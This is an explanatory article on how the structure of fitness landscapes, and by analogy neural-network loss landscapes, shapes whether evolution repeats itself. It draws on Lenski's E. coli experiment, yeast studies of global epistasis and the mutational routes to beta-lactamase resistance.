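# How the structure of fitness landscapes and loss landscapes makes outcomes repeatable

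## What are fitness and loss landscapes, and what counts as a repeatable outcome?

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype. A genotype is an organism's genetic sequence, or the part of it under study, and fitness measures how well organisms with that genotype reproduce. A loss landscape assigns a training error, or loss, to every setting of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Natural selection tends to move populations towards higher fitness, and training moves networks towards lower loss. Both processes search a space far too large to cover, and in both one can ask whether two searches from the same start will end in the same place.

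Biologists were the first to ask whether outcomes are repeatable. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying "life's tape" and expected a very different living world each time, because small early accidents would send history down another path. Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like humans was close to inevitable, because unrelated lineages have so often evolved similar forms. Their disagreement is partly about what counts as the same outcome. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, which is a repeat if the outcome is a kind of eye, but not if it is a species or a gene sequence.

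Fitness landscapes let researchers quantify the dispute over whether evolution is repeatable. In *Replaying the Tape of Life*, Lobkovsky and Koonin (2012) asked a narrower question than Gould's: how similar are the evolutionary routes between a known start and a known end? Based on laboratory experiments and small measured landscapes, they judged that a replay might resemble actual life more than Gould expected. Their evidence concerns short-term evolution in a fixed environment, which is very different from the history of animals.

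### Genotypes and fitness

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. Genes come in variants called alleles, and a genotype is a combination of them. In the landscape, genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours, and the height at each genotype is its fitness. Two alleles at each of five genes make 32 combinations, and each combination is one change away from five others and two changes away from ten, as Pigliucci recounts in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes* (2008). Wright assumed that a real species has at least 1,000 genes. With ten alleles per gene, 1,000 genes make 10^1000 combinations, and any population contains only a tiny fraction of them.

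Wright worried that populations would get stuck on a peak. He wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", but higher peaks may lie beyond valleys of low fitness. He proposed that a species divided into many small local groups could cross these valleys, because chance would move some of the groups off their peak.

Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, used the same idea to answer a critic named Salisbury. Salisbury had calculated that possible protein sequences vastly outnumber all the proteins that could ever have existed on Earth, so mutation should almost never produce a useful one. Maynard Smith compared evolution to a word game in which the player changes WORD into GENE one letter at a time, and every step must be a word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Evolution has to follow a similar rule because selection usually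 removes a useless intermediate before a second mutation can rescue it. It therefore depends on working proteins having working neighbours, which differ from them by one amino acid. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, 19 for each position, and the genetic code puts about 1,000 of them within reach of a single mutation. If on average more than one of these is as good as the original in some environment, working proteins form a network that evolution can follow, even if working sequences are extremely rare in the space as a whole.

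In an invented example, the starting genotype has fitness 1.00, mutation A alone raises it to 1.02, mutation B alone raises it to 1.03, and the two together give 1.01. Each mutation helps on its own but does harm when the other is already present. This is an example of epistasis, which is any dependence of a mutation's effect on the other mutations present. The genotype with A alone and the genotype with B alone are both peaks, since each is fitter than all its one-mutation neighbours. An accessible path is a series of single mutations, each of which raises fitness, and the adaptive basin of a peak is the set of all genotypes from which an accessible path leads to it. The starting genotype and the double mutant each belong to both basins. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* that adaptive basins, unlike river basins, can overlap,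 and that they stop overlapping only if the population always takes the steepest step.

The usual model of how a population reaches a peak is the adaptive walk, in which the population takes one beneficial mutation at a time. The model assumes strong selection and rare mutations, so that each successful mutation spreads to every individual before the next one appears. Even a beneficial mutation often dies out by chance while only a few individuals carry it. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, derives the probability that it spreads, which for small advantages is proportional to the advantage. B, with a 3 per cent advantage, therefore spreads first 60 per cent of the time, and A, with a 2 per cent advantage, does so 40 per cent of the time. Even complete knowledge of this landscape would therefore not be enough to predict where a given population will end.

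### Weights and loss

A neural network is a formula that turns inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph, into outputs, such as the name of an animal. Its training data pair inputs xᵢ with wanted outputs yᵢ, and the loss is the average penalty over the n pairs:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output, and ℓ is the penalty when that output differs from yᵢ. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats training as a search for low points on this surface. The search nearly always uses some form of gradient descent, in which the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats many times.

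Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained on a single example with input 1 and target output 1. The loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the loss is 0.56 and its slope in each weight is −0.75. With a step size of 0.1, both weights increase to 0.575 and the loss falls to 0.45. Further steps bring the weights towards 1 and 1, where the loss is zero. A run that starts at −0.5 and −0.5 moves towards −1 and −1 instead, where the loss is also zero. Both finished networks multiply their input by 1, so they always give the same output.

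In a real training run, the seed is the number that fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. (Order matters because each step normally uses only a small batch of examples.) Networks trained from different seeds correspond only loosely to replicate populations, although researchers often treat them as counterparts. Replicate populations start from the same genotype, whereas networks with different seeds usually start from different weights drawn by the same rule. Two runs with the same initial weights but different data orders are a closer match. The search processes also differ. Gradient descent uses the slope to determine each step, while mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and selection acts on them afterwards.

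### Why drawings mislead

Illustrations usually show fitness and loss landscapes as hills and valleys over a flat map. Wright drew a fitness landscape this way because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics, but he admitted in the same paper that an accurate drawing would need about 9,000 dimensions. Pigliucci further objects that genotypes cannot be arranged on a page so that each sits next to its real neighbours, so the contour lines in Wright's drawing cannot be read like those on a map.

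The number of neighbours affects how common peaks are. If fitness values are assigned to genotypes at random, a genotype with N neighbours has a 1/(N + 1) probability of being a peak, because it must be the fittest of N + 1 genotypes. That probability is one in five on a paper grid where each point has four neighbours, and one in 1,901 for a protein with 1,900 neighbours. Peaks, where evolution can get stuck, are therefore a much smaller share of genotypes than a drawing suggests, although the 20^100 possible sequences would still include an astronomical number of them. Extra dimensions also add indirect paths to a peak. Srivastava and colleagues review work in which a peak seemed hard to reach when there were few alleles at each position, but gained new accessible paths once the researchers allowed more. Every measured landscape is a small part of a much larger one, so it can make evolution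 look more constrained than it is.

Networks have the same problem on a larger scale because they can have billions of weights or more. A level point on the surface is a minimum only if the loss rises in every direction. With so many directions, one might expect most level points to be saddles, where the loss still falls in at least one direction. Huang and Deng trace this expectation to an analogy with disordered magnets and caution that its assumptions remain unverified for practical networks. Drawings can also show a ridge between two solutions even when a curved path of low loss connects them.

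### What two runs can agree on

The strictest way to compare two runs is by their genotypes or weights. A looser way is by phenotype, meaning the organisms' forms and workings, or, for networks, by function, meaning the output a network gives for each input. The loosest way is by fitness or loss. Runs that match on a stricter comparison should also match closely on the looser ones, because the same genotype in the same environment should give much the same phenotype, and the same phenotype should give the same fitness. But runs that match on a looser comparison can still differ on a stricter one. The two toy networks, for example, have exactly the same function and loss but no weight in common.

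In living things, outcomes tend to be more repeatable at the looser levels of description. According to the review *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018), the response of traits to selection is extremely reproducible, and repeated laboratory experiments have produced mutations in strikingly similar genes and pathways, but with much less agreement at single letters of DNA. Equal performance is weak evidence of any deeper likeness. Lobkovsky and Koonin cite *Escherichia coli* bacteria that adapted to glucose through mutations in five different gene regions. The mutants all did equally well on glucose but differed greatly on other nutrients. Similarly, two networks that each label 90 per cent of test pictures correctly can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of them if their errors fall on different pictures.

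Weights pose a further difficulty because they vary continuously, so two seeds almost never give identical values. Many of the differences don't affect the function the network computes. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections changes the weights but leaves the function the same. Researchers therefore have to say which settings they count as the same. One option is to group solutions by loss basin, a region of weight space where the loss along a straight line between any two solutions never rises above the loss at the ends.

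Populations can repeatedly reach the same endpoint by different routes. Suppose that five mutations each add a fixed amount of fitness, regardless of which others are present. There is one peak, and every adaptive walk reaches it. But the mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, all uphill at every step, and if the orders are equally likely, two populations have a 1 in 120 chance of taking the same one. Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin (2011), in *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes*, call the trajectory on such a landscape "maximally ambiguous". Epistasis can make some orders include a step that lowers fitness, which makes the route easier to predict, but it can also add peaks, which makes the endpoint harder to predict. The claim that ruggedness makes evolution more predictable may therefore be true of the route but false of the endpoint.

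### The probability of agreement

Let outcome i have probability pᵢ. Two independent runs both end there with probability pᵢ², and adding up over all outcomes gives the chance that they agree:

P₂ = Σ pᵢ²

Krug applies this to the first mutation that spreads in each of two populations. With m possible outcomes, P₂ has its smallest value, 1/m, when all are equally likely. In *Unpredictable repeatability in molecular evolution*, Das and Krug (2022) therefore treat 1/P₂ as an effective number of outcomes, the number of equally likely outcomes that would give the same chance of agreement. They also replace the squares in P₂ with cubes or higher powers to get the chance that three or more runs all agree.

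| Probabilities of the outcomes | Two runs agree | Effective number | Three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.28 |

The first two rows both have four endpoints, but the first behaves like a search with about two. The last row is the two-peak case with mutations A and B. It has the same P₂ as the first row, even though the first has one clear favourite and three rare alternatives, while the last has two peaks that are not far from equally likely. Comparing three runs at a time distinguishes these two searches.

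P₂ depends on how finely we sort the outcomes. If the endpoint with probability 0.7 and one of those with probability 0.1 share a phenotype, the probabilities become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and P₂ rises to 0.66. Merging outcomes can only raise P₂, because (p + q)² exceeds p² + q². Some of the extra repeatability of phenotypes therefore comes from merging outcomes, and a figure for repeatability means little unless we know which level it refers to.

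The same sum works for whole routes, but it is strict, because two routes that differ only in the order of two steps count as different. Lobkovsky and colleagues instead use the mean path divergence, the expected distance in mutations between two routes drawn according to their probabilities. By this measure, evolution spread over a hundred nearly identical routes is more predictable than evolution split between two very different ones. Another measure is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero for one certain route and ln n for n equally likely ones. In *A computational method for predicting the most likely evolutionary trajectories* (2023), simulations of drug resistance evolving in the same enzyme of two malaria parasites gave an entropy of 1.19 for *Plasmodium falciparum* and 2.82 for *Plasmodium vivax*, out of a possible 4.16. These values are equivalent to about 3 and 17 equally likely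 routes, out of 64 possible routes.

How often evolution repeats itself depends on how the advantages of the available mutations are distributed, as well as on how many mutations there are. Das and Krug put the number of beneficial point mutations open to *E. coli* at perhaps 10,000. If the advantages of n such mutations follow an exponential distribution, two populations share the first one to spread with probability 2/(n + 1), or about one in 5,000 here. Some experiments point instead to heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few mutations are far better than the rest and repeatability depends much less on the number of options. With the heaviest tails, the probability of agreement averages 1 − α however many mutations are available, where α, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the tail thins out. At α = 0.5, two populations would agree half the time, on average, even with unlimited options.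 Measurements on 48 resistance mutations in a bacterial enzyme fit the general pattern, with an effective number of mutations that was about half the actual number at the lowest dose of antibiotic and fell as the dose rose. Two organisms with the same heavy-tailed distribution can still differ greatly in repeatability, because so much depends on how far the best one or two mutations happen to stand out.

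## What repeats when populations evolve again from the same start?

Researchers can use bacteria to run a small version of an experiment that Gould thought impossible, replaying the history of life. Bacteria pass through several generations a day, and frozen samples stay alive for years, so a researcher can start many populations from one strain and later return to any stage of their history. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single clone (a strain of genetically identical cells) and gave them all the same glucose solution.

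Travisano and colleagues used these populations in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (1995). After 2,000 generations they took one clone from each of the twelve populations, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. This design separates the effects of adaptation, chance, and history. Adaptation is the change in the average of all 36 populations. Differences among the three populations from one clone must come from chance, because they started out the same. Any further differences between populations from different clones come from history.

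The clones had adapted to glucose through different mutations, and at first their fitness on maltose varied widely. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that adaptation to maltose quickly erased most of these differences. Cell size, which was only weakly connected with fitness, depended more on history and chance.

### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

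Lenski's original populations are still evolving. Every day the laboratory moves 1 per cent of each culture into fresh solution, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations. It freezes a sample every 500 generations. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so apart from a harmless marker in half of the populations, every genetic difference between the flasks began as a new mutation. To measure fitness, researchers let evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain and compare the two growth rates.

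Fitness has risen along a similar curve in most of the flasks. The average after t generations, relative to the ancestor, is close to

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

By this formula, fitness rises 26 per cent in the first 2,000 generations but less than 2 per cent between generations 50,000 and 60,000. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested the formula with more than 1,100 competitions among nine of the populations. The formula, which sets no upper limit on fitness, predicted a gain of 3.9 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while a rival curve with an upper limit predicted 1.3 per cent. The actual gain was 5.1 per cent, so the populations had not yet reached a peak.

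The twelve populations resembled each other in more than fitness. All evolved larger cells and faster growth, and all lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, as Blount reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011). At least three genes had mutated in all twelve, although most had mutated in none. When the same gene mutated in several populations, the exact mutation nearly always differed.

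Even the agreement in fitness is imperfect. At generation 60,000, two typical populations still differed by several per cent, partly because some populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than the ancestor's. Selection had made the populations similar in fitness on glucose, the sugar they evolved on, but after 2,000 generations their fitness changes varied a hundred times more on maltose and lactose than on glucose.

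The exact same mutations recur more often when few useful ones are available. Lobkovsky and Koonin describe two lines of a virus that each acquired over a dozen mutations and shared half of them. They also compare *E. coli* populations evolving resistance to different antibiotics. Resistance to trimethoprim came from mutations in one gene and its control region, in nearly the same order each time. Resistance to chloramphenicol and doxycycline involved about a dozen genes, and the populations shared few exact mutations.

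### The population that learned to eat citrate

The solution in Lenski's flasks also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present, so it went unused for more than 30,000 generations. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved the ability to use it, and that population later grew to several times its former size. None of the other eleven populations has evolved this ability.

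The delay had two plausible explanations. The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that only this population happened to have. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) realized that they could use frozen samples to distinguish between these explanations. If one rare mutation was enough, the ancestor should produce citrate users as readily as its late descendants do.

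Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from clones taken at many points in the history of an E. coli population that had evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. No citrate user appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The ability evolved again only from clones of generation 20,000 or later, and only rarely. At least one earlier mutation had therefore raised the chance of the final mutation that let cells use citrate. Blount later traced that final mutation to a duplication that placed the gene for a citrate transporter beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

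Competition in the flask mattered too. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that using citrate would have given the ancestor a slight advantage, but any early citrate user would have lost to rivals that were rapidly improving on glucose. Some of those improvements then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, including one in the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell (Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*). By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

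*E. coli* evolves citrate use more easily under other conditions. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no second population has evolved it in another 20 years. Yet their own group obtained citrate users by selecting for them directly, and the mutations were equivalent to those in Lenski's experiment. The replays therefore show that history mattered for this strain in this environment, but they do not show that evolving citrate use is nearly impossible for *E. coli* in general.

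Eleven of the twelve populations do not use citrate, so two chosen at random match on this trait five times out of six. That figure does not show how much citrate use changed the twelfth population's size, food supply and later evolution.

*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that later mutations depend on earlier ones only because a mutation's effect can change with the mutations that came before it. This dependence doesn't always make populations diverge. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that it was frequent even though outcomes were very similar. If nearly every population acquires the same first mutation, the mutations that depend on it can recur as well.

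### 640 populations of yeast

Twelve populations are too few to show whether a starting genotype matters because of its fitness or because of its particular mutations. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues (2014) tested this with a much larger experiment in *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity*. They started 432 lines from one yeast clone and let them evolve separately for 250 generations. They then chose one clone from each of 64 lines to cover a range of fitness. These 64 founders differed by only a few mutations, some helpful and some harmful. They started ten populations from each founder and let all 640 evolve for another 500 generations.

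Fitness rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and the gaps between populations narrowed steadily. The researchers then divided the variation in fitness gains among its sources. Differences among the ten populations from each founder showed the effect of chance. They split the founder's effect into the part predictable from its fitness alone and the part that depended on its specific genotype.

| Source of variation in fitness gain | After 250 generations | After 500 generations |
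|---|---|---|
| Founder's fitness | 31% | 46% |
| Founder's specific genotype | 3% | 4% |
| Chance | 49% | 29% |
| Measurement error | 17% | 21% |

After 500 generations, differences between founders explained half of the variation in how much fitness the populations gained, and the founders' initial fitness explained nearly all of that half. Populations descended from less fit founders gained more. Founders with equal fitness but different mutations usually produced similar average gains, with a few exceptions. A founder's fitness predicts the average gain of its ten populations much better than the gain of any one of them.

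Of the 1,150 new mutations found in just over 100 evolved genomes, all but four were unique. Some genes did mutate repeatedly, with 24 mutated in at least three populations, compared with about four expected by chance. But populations from the same founder were no more likely to share mutated genes than populations from different founders.

This last result helped to explain why fitter founders improved more slowly. Their descendants acquired as many useful mutations as the others, which counts against the idea that yeast has a limited number of faults to repair and that fitter founders had fewer left. If each mutation helped only in combination with particular partners, populations from the same founder should have shared more mutations than populations from different founders, but they did not.

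The remaining possibility was global epistasis, in which the effect of a mutation depends on the rest of the genome mainly through the organism's overall fitness. Kryazhimskiy and colleagues tested this directly by deleting three genes, one at a time, from 18 strains of differing fitness. The benefit of each deletion shrank as the strain's fitness rose, and was close to zero in strains about 8 per cent fitter than the original clone. Biologists call this pattern diminishing returns.

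Diminishing returns make populations converge in fitness, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the next mutation always adds 4 percentage points minus half of the fitness already gained. A population at 0 moves to 4, then to 6. A population that starts at 4 moves to 6, then to 7. The gap between them falls from 4 points to 2 and then to 1, whichever genes are involved, but the rule does not make their genotypes more similar.

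Less fit populations do not always improve faster, even in Lenski's experiment. One of his populations had the lowest fitness of the nine measured at generation 40,000, yet over the next 20,000 generations its fitness rose by only 2.5 per cent, less than any other's. Lenski and colleagues infer that it had moved into a part of the landscape with poorer opportunities for improvement, and that the strength of diminishing returns varies between regions.

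### Why would a mutation help less in a fitter organism?

In the simplest explanation, the effects of mutations add up on some hidden trait, such as the speed at which a cell imports sugar, and fitness rises with that trait but gradually levels off. The same improvement in the trait would then add less fitness when the trait is already high. Mutations would affect the trait independently and interact only through the way it translates into fitness.

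Experiments tend to find that harmful mutations do more damage in fitter organisms, as Reddy and Desai note in *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* (2021). A levelling curve implies the opposite, because it is flatter at high fitness. Reddy and Desai argue that the greater harm from harmful mutations and the smaller gains from beneficial ones both arise when a mutation interacts differently with each of many others.

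Fitter organisms have more to lose from a mutation, so helpful mutations tend to help them less and harmful ones tend to harm them more. Suppose fitness is the sum of 100 contributions, and a mutation replaces ten of them with new random values. If an organism is 10 points above average, those ten contributions hold, on average, 1 point of its advantage, so the expected loss is 1 point. For an organism 20 points above average, the expected loss is 2 points. The trend is only an average, and a particular mutation may do much better or worse in a particular genome. Reddy and Desai derived how the strength of the trend should relate to the scatter around it, and existing data matched their prediction.

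Fitness converges under both explanations, but the consequences for genotypes differ. If fitness always rises with an additive trait, a helpful mutation can lose most of its benefit but never become harmful. The landscape then has a single peak, and populations with enough time and the same available mutations should eventually reach the same genotype. If the trend comes from many separate interactions, a mutation can help in one genome and harm in another. The landscape can then have many peaks, and populations of similar fitness may never become genetically alike.

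### A test inside one gene

In *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape*, Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025) looked for global epistasis on a much smaller scale. They reanalysed fitness measurements for nearly all 262,144 versions of a nine-letter stretch of *E. coli* DNA, part of the gene for DHFR, the enzyme that trimethoprim blocks. At each position, any of the four DNA letters can change into any of the other three, which makes 108 possible mutations. Each mutation can occur in 65,536 backgrounds, which are the combinations of letters at the other eight positions.

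For each of the 108 mutations, Baheti and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicted the mutation's effect from background fitness. The line explained more than 40 per cent of the variation in effect for only 16 mutations, 14 of which were at the two positions most important to the enzyme. For 77 mutations it explained less than 20 per cent. The researchers conclude that there are two kinds of mutation, a small group that follows global epistasis and a majority that does not.

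The journal *eLife* published the paper with an assessment that called its evidence inadequate. The first objection is that the cutoffs are arbitrary. Fifteen mutations fall between 20 and 40 per cent, so the two kinds could be the ends of a continuous range. The second objection is that the analysis ignores measurement error, which could distort the result in either direction. If a background's fitness is measured too high, the mutation's effect is measured too low by the same amount, which creates false diminishing returns. Random error also blurs a real trend, and this may matter a great deal here because about 93 per cent of the sequences belong to a low-fitness group where true differences could be small. The third objection is that the analysis does not deal adequately with curved relationships, which a straight line can miss.

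Even if better analysis confirms the count of 16, that would not overturn the yeast result. Nine letters of DNA contain few interactions to average over, whereas the yeast mutations were scattered across the genome. Baheti and colleagues also found that a sequence's fitness predicted the overall spread of effects among its possible mutations well. That spread affects how fast a population adapts, so fitness gains could be predictable even where the effects of most individual mutations are not.

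### From flasks to longer histories

Repeated evolution is most likely among populations founded from one clone. Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies and found that adaptation is less able to make populations converge when they have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments. The evidence is mixed, though. In *Genetic variation in adaptability and pleiotropy in budding yeast* (2017), 230 founders differed by about 25,000 mutations on average, far more than the founders used in 2014, yet later adaptation still erased much of the difference in fitness. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, found that recent and distant history both affected bacterial fitness, but only recent history did so predictably. Pearless and Freed (2024), in *Unravelling the factors of evolutionary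 repeatability*, see no clear link across studies between how closely related populations are and how often they evolve in parallel.

Lenski's experiment is limited by its short duration. His bacteria had completed 65,000 generations by 2018, which would take humans about 1.6 million years at 25 years per generation. Gould was writing about animals that lived more than 500 million years ago. The bacteria also encounter few new conditions. Their temperature and food supply stay constant, no other species arrives, and glucose is the only major food that the ancestor could use. Differences that hardly matter on glucose could become important if the food changed, as the results on maltose and lactose suggest.

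Sister populations may also evolve alike because of their shared past. Blount argues that this past may have narrowed the options for all twelve populations, because their common ancestor was already suited to certain solutions. The repeated outcome would then depend on the ancestor, and founding more populations from the same clone would not reveal this. Comparisons between distant species can expose such constraints. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a kind of lemur, both find grubs in dead wood and dig them out, but with different anatomy, since primates have no beaks and birds have no fingers.

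## How do interactions between mutations limit the routes evolution can take?

Earlier mutations raised the chance that one of Lenski's populations would evolve citrate use. They can also close off a route by making a later mutation harmful when it would otherwise have helped.

Let f₀ be the fitness of a starting genotype, f_A and f_B its fitness with mutation A or B alone, and f_AB its fitness with both. If the mutations do not interact, their effects add up, so Krug measures epistasis as the departure from that sum:

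ε = f_AB − f_A − f_B + f₀

The routes open to evolution depend less on the size of ε than on whether ε reverses the effect of a mutation. The fitness values below are invented.

| Kind of epistasis | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Uphill orders from neither to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.05 | A then B, B then A |
| Magnitude | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 | A then B, B then A |
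| Simple sign | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.05 | B then A |
| Reciprocal sign | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.05 | None |

In magnitude epistasis, a mutation's effect changes in size but not direction. For example, mutation A might add 0.02 to fitness on its own but only 0.01 after mutation B. Global epistasis is often of this kind.

In simple sign epistasis, the effect of one of two mutations switches between harmful and helpful depending on whether the other is present. Mutation A is harmful alone but helpful after mutation B, while B always helps. Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, give an example from HIV. A change to the tenth amino acid of one viral enzyme makes the virus less resistant to the drug saquinavir on its own, but more resistant if either of two other mutations is already present.

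In reciprocal sign epistasis, whether each mutation helps or harms depends on whether the other is present. In the last row, each is harmful without the other, so the starting genotype and the double mutant are both peaks. The earlier example, in which A and B each helped alone but harmed when added to the other, is also reciprocal, but its peaks are the two single mutants.

### How many orders are open?

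If d mutations separate a genotype from the fittest one, they can occur in d! orders (d × (d − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 orders for four mutations and over 3.6 million for ten. Without sign epistasis, each site has one allele that is better whatever the rest of the genotype, and the fittest genotype has all of these better alleles. Every step towards it then raises fitness, so selection can follow all d! orders. Every step away from it lowers fitness, so selection cannot take detours. Conversely, Weinreich, Watson and Chao proved that if there is sign epistasis anywhere in a landscape, there is some genotype from which selection cannot follow at least one of the shortest routes to the top. Magnitude epistasis alone, however strong, does not block any of these routes.

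An RNA gene that differs at four positions between two species of *Vibrio* bacteria illustrates how interactions between mutations can limit the routes evolution can take. Researchers built all 14 intermediate versions of the gene. Only five of the 24 orders in which the four changes could occur avoided a version with reduced activity.

Sign epistasis also opens longer routes. In the simple-sign row of the table, a population with A alone can gain B and reach the peak in one step. It can also lose A, gain B and then regain A, with fitness rising at each step, from 0.99 to 1.00, 1.03 and 1.05. Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes*, proved that a landscape contains detours with such reversals exactly when it contains simple sign epistasis. Indirect routes appear to be common. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global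 Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, a study of the DNA sites that three regulatory proteins bind, uphill routes to a peak were on average 1.5 to 1.8 steps longer than the shortest distance.

### How likely is each order?

An open route may still be an unlikely one. The 60 and 40 per cent chances in the earlier two-peak example follow from a general rule for adaptive walks. If the available beneficial mutations have small advantages and arise equally often, the probability that mutation k, with advantage s_k, is the next to spread is

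q_k = s_k / Σ sᵢ

Suppose three mutations are available, with advantages of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, and each one's probability of being the next step is proportional to its advantage. The probabilities are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and two populations take the same step with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If the three advantages were equal, that probability would be 0.33. If an earlier mutation has made the second one harmful, the other two have probabilities of 6/7 and 1/7, and the chance that both populations take the same step rises to 0.76. The probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, with the advantages recalculated after each step.

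The adaptive walk model assumes that mutations spread one at a time, which is far from true in large populations of microbes. Krug estimates that the time a beneficial mutation takes to spread in Lenski's flasks is about 2,000 times the average wait for another one capable of spreading. Several beneficial mutations therefore compete at once, and those with large advantages win more often than the rule predicts.

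### Five mutations in a resistance gene

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, applied this reasoning to a real gene. Many bacteria survive penicillin and related antibiotics by making beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drugs down. The common form of the enzyme does little against a newer antibiotic, cefotaxime. Five mutations together raise the dose needed to stop the bacteria, from 0.088 to about 4,100 micrograms per millilitre. Four of the mutations each replace one amino acid. The fifth, g4205a, lies outside the protein-coding part of the gene and makes the cell produce more of the enzyme.

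The researchers built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put them into *E. coli*, and measured resistance as a stand-in for fitness. Only 18 of the 120 possible orders raised resistance at every step. Of the other 102, 72 failed at the first step because they begin with one of the three mutations that don't raise resistance on their own.

Only one mutation, G238S, helped in all 16 of its possible backgrounds. M182T helped in eight, made no clear difference in five and was harmful in three. G238S makes the enzyme break down cefotaxime faster, but it also makes the protein less stable and more likely to clump. M182T stabilises the protein but slows the enzyme slightly, so it doesn't help when the protein is already stable. When G238S is present, adding M182T raises resistance from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre.

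The 18 open orders differ greatly in how likely they are. Weinreich and colleagues estimated their probabilities in two ways, first by giving every beneficial mutation the same chance of spreading next, and then by favouring mutations with larger effects. Half of all populations would follow just four of the orders by the first method and two by the second. The ten most likely orders would account for about 90 per cent of populations by the first method and about 99 per cent by the second.

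Even if every available beneficial mutation is equally likely to come next, some orders are more likely than others because they pass through genotypes with few alternatives. One order starts with G238S, one of two beneficial mutations available, and continues with E104K, one of three. Only one beneficial mutation is available at each later step, so the whole order has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or one in six. Swapping the second and third mutations produces the same triple mutant, but the genotype before it has three beneficial mutations available instead of one, so the swapped order is a third as likely.

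Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, used the same data, with one measurement corrected, to calculate the probability that two populations acquire the mutations in the same order. The probability is 7.8 per cent if all beneficial mutations are equally likely to spread and 20.9 per cent if those with larger benefits are more likely to spread. It would be 0.8 per cent if all 120 orders were possible and equally likely.

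Roy then allowed mutations that leave resistance unchanged, which raised the number of open orders from 18 to 78. The chance of agreement fell from 7.8 per cent to 7.4 per cent when these mutations spread only 1 per cent as often as beneficial ones, and to 1.9 per cent when they spread just as often. When Roy allowed two mutations to occur in a single step, this opened 147 routes, and the chance of agreement fell to 3.6 per cent if double steps were 5 per cent as likely as single ones. The number of open routes is therefore a poor guide to repeatability, because many may hardly ever be used.

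Weinreich and colleagues concluded that replaying the evolution of proteins might be "surprisingly repetitive". Their evidence supports this more for the route proteins take than for where they end up, because they chose five mutations that work well together and considered only routes that end with all five. Bacteria outside the laboratory have other mutations available, can acquire genes from one another and are exposed to more than one antibiotic.

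Later work supports the finding that evolution tends to follow a few routes. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports that a few routes accounted for most of the probability in every part of a protein landscape analysed in this way. Petrungaro, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Function-specific epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories towards antibiotic resistance*, studied the evolution of bacteria with different genetic backgrounds. Most backgrounds led to resistance by a common path. Whether a background departed from that path, as a minority did, depended on which cell function it had disturbed rather than on the bacteria's initial fitness.

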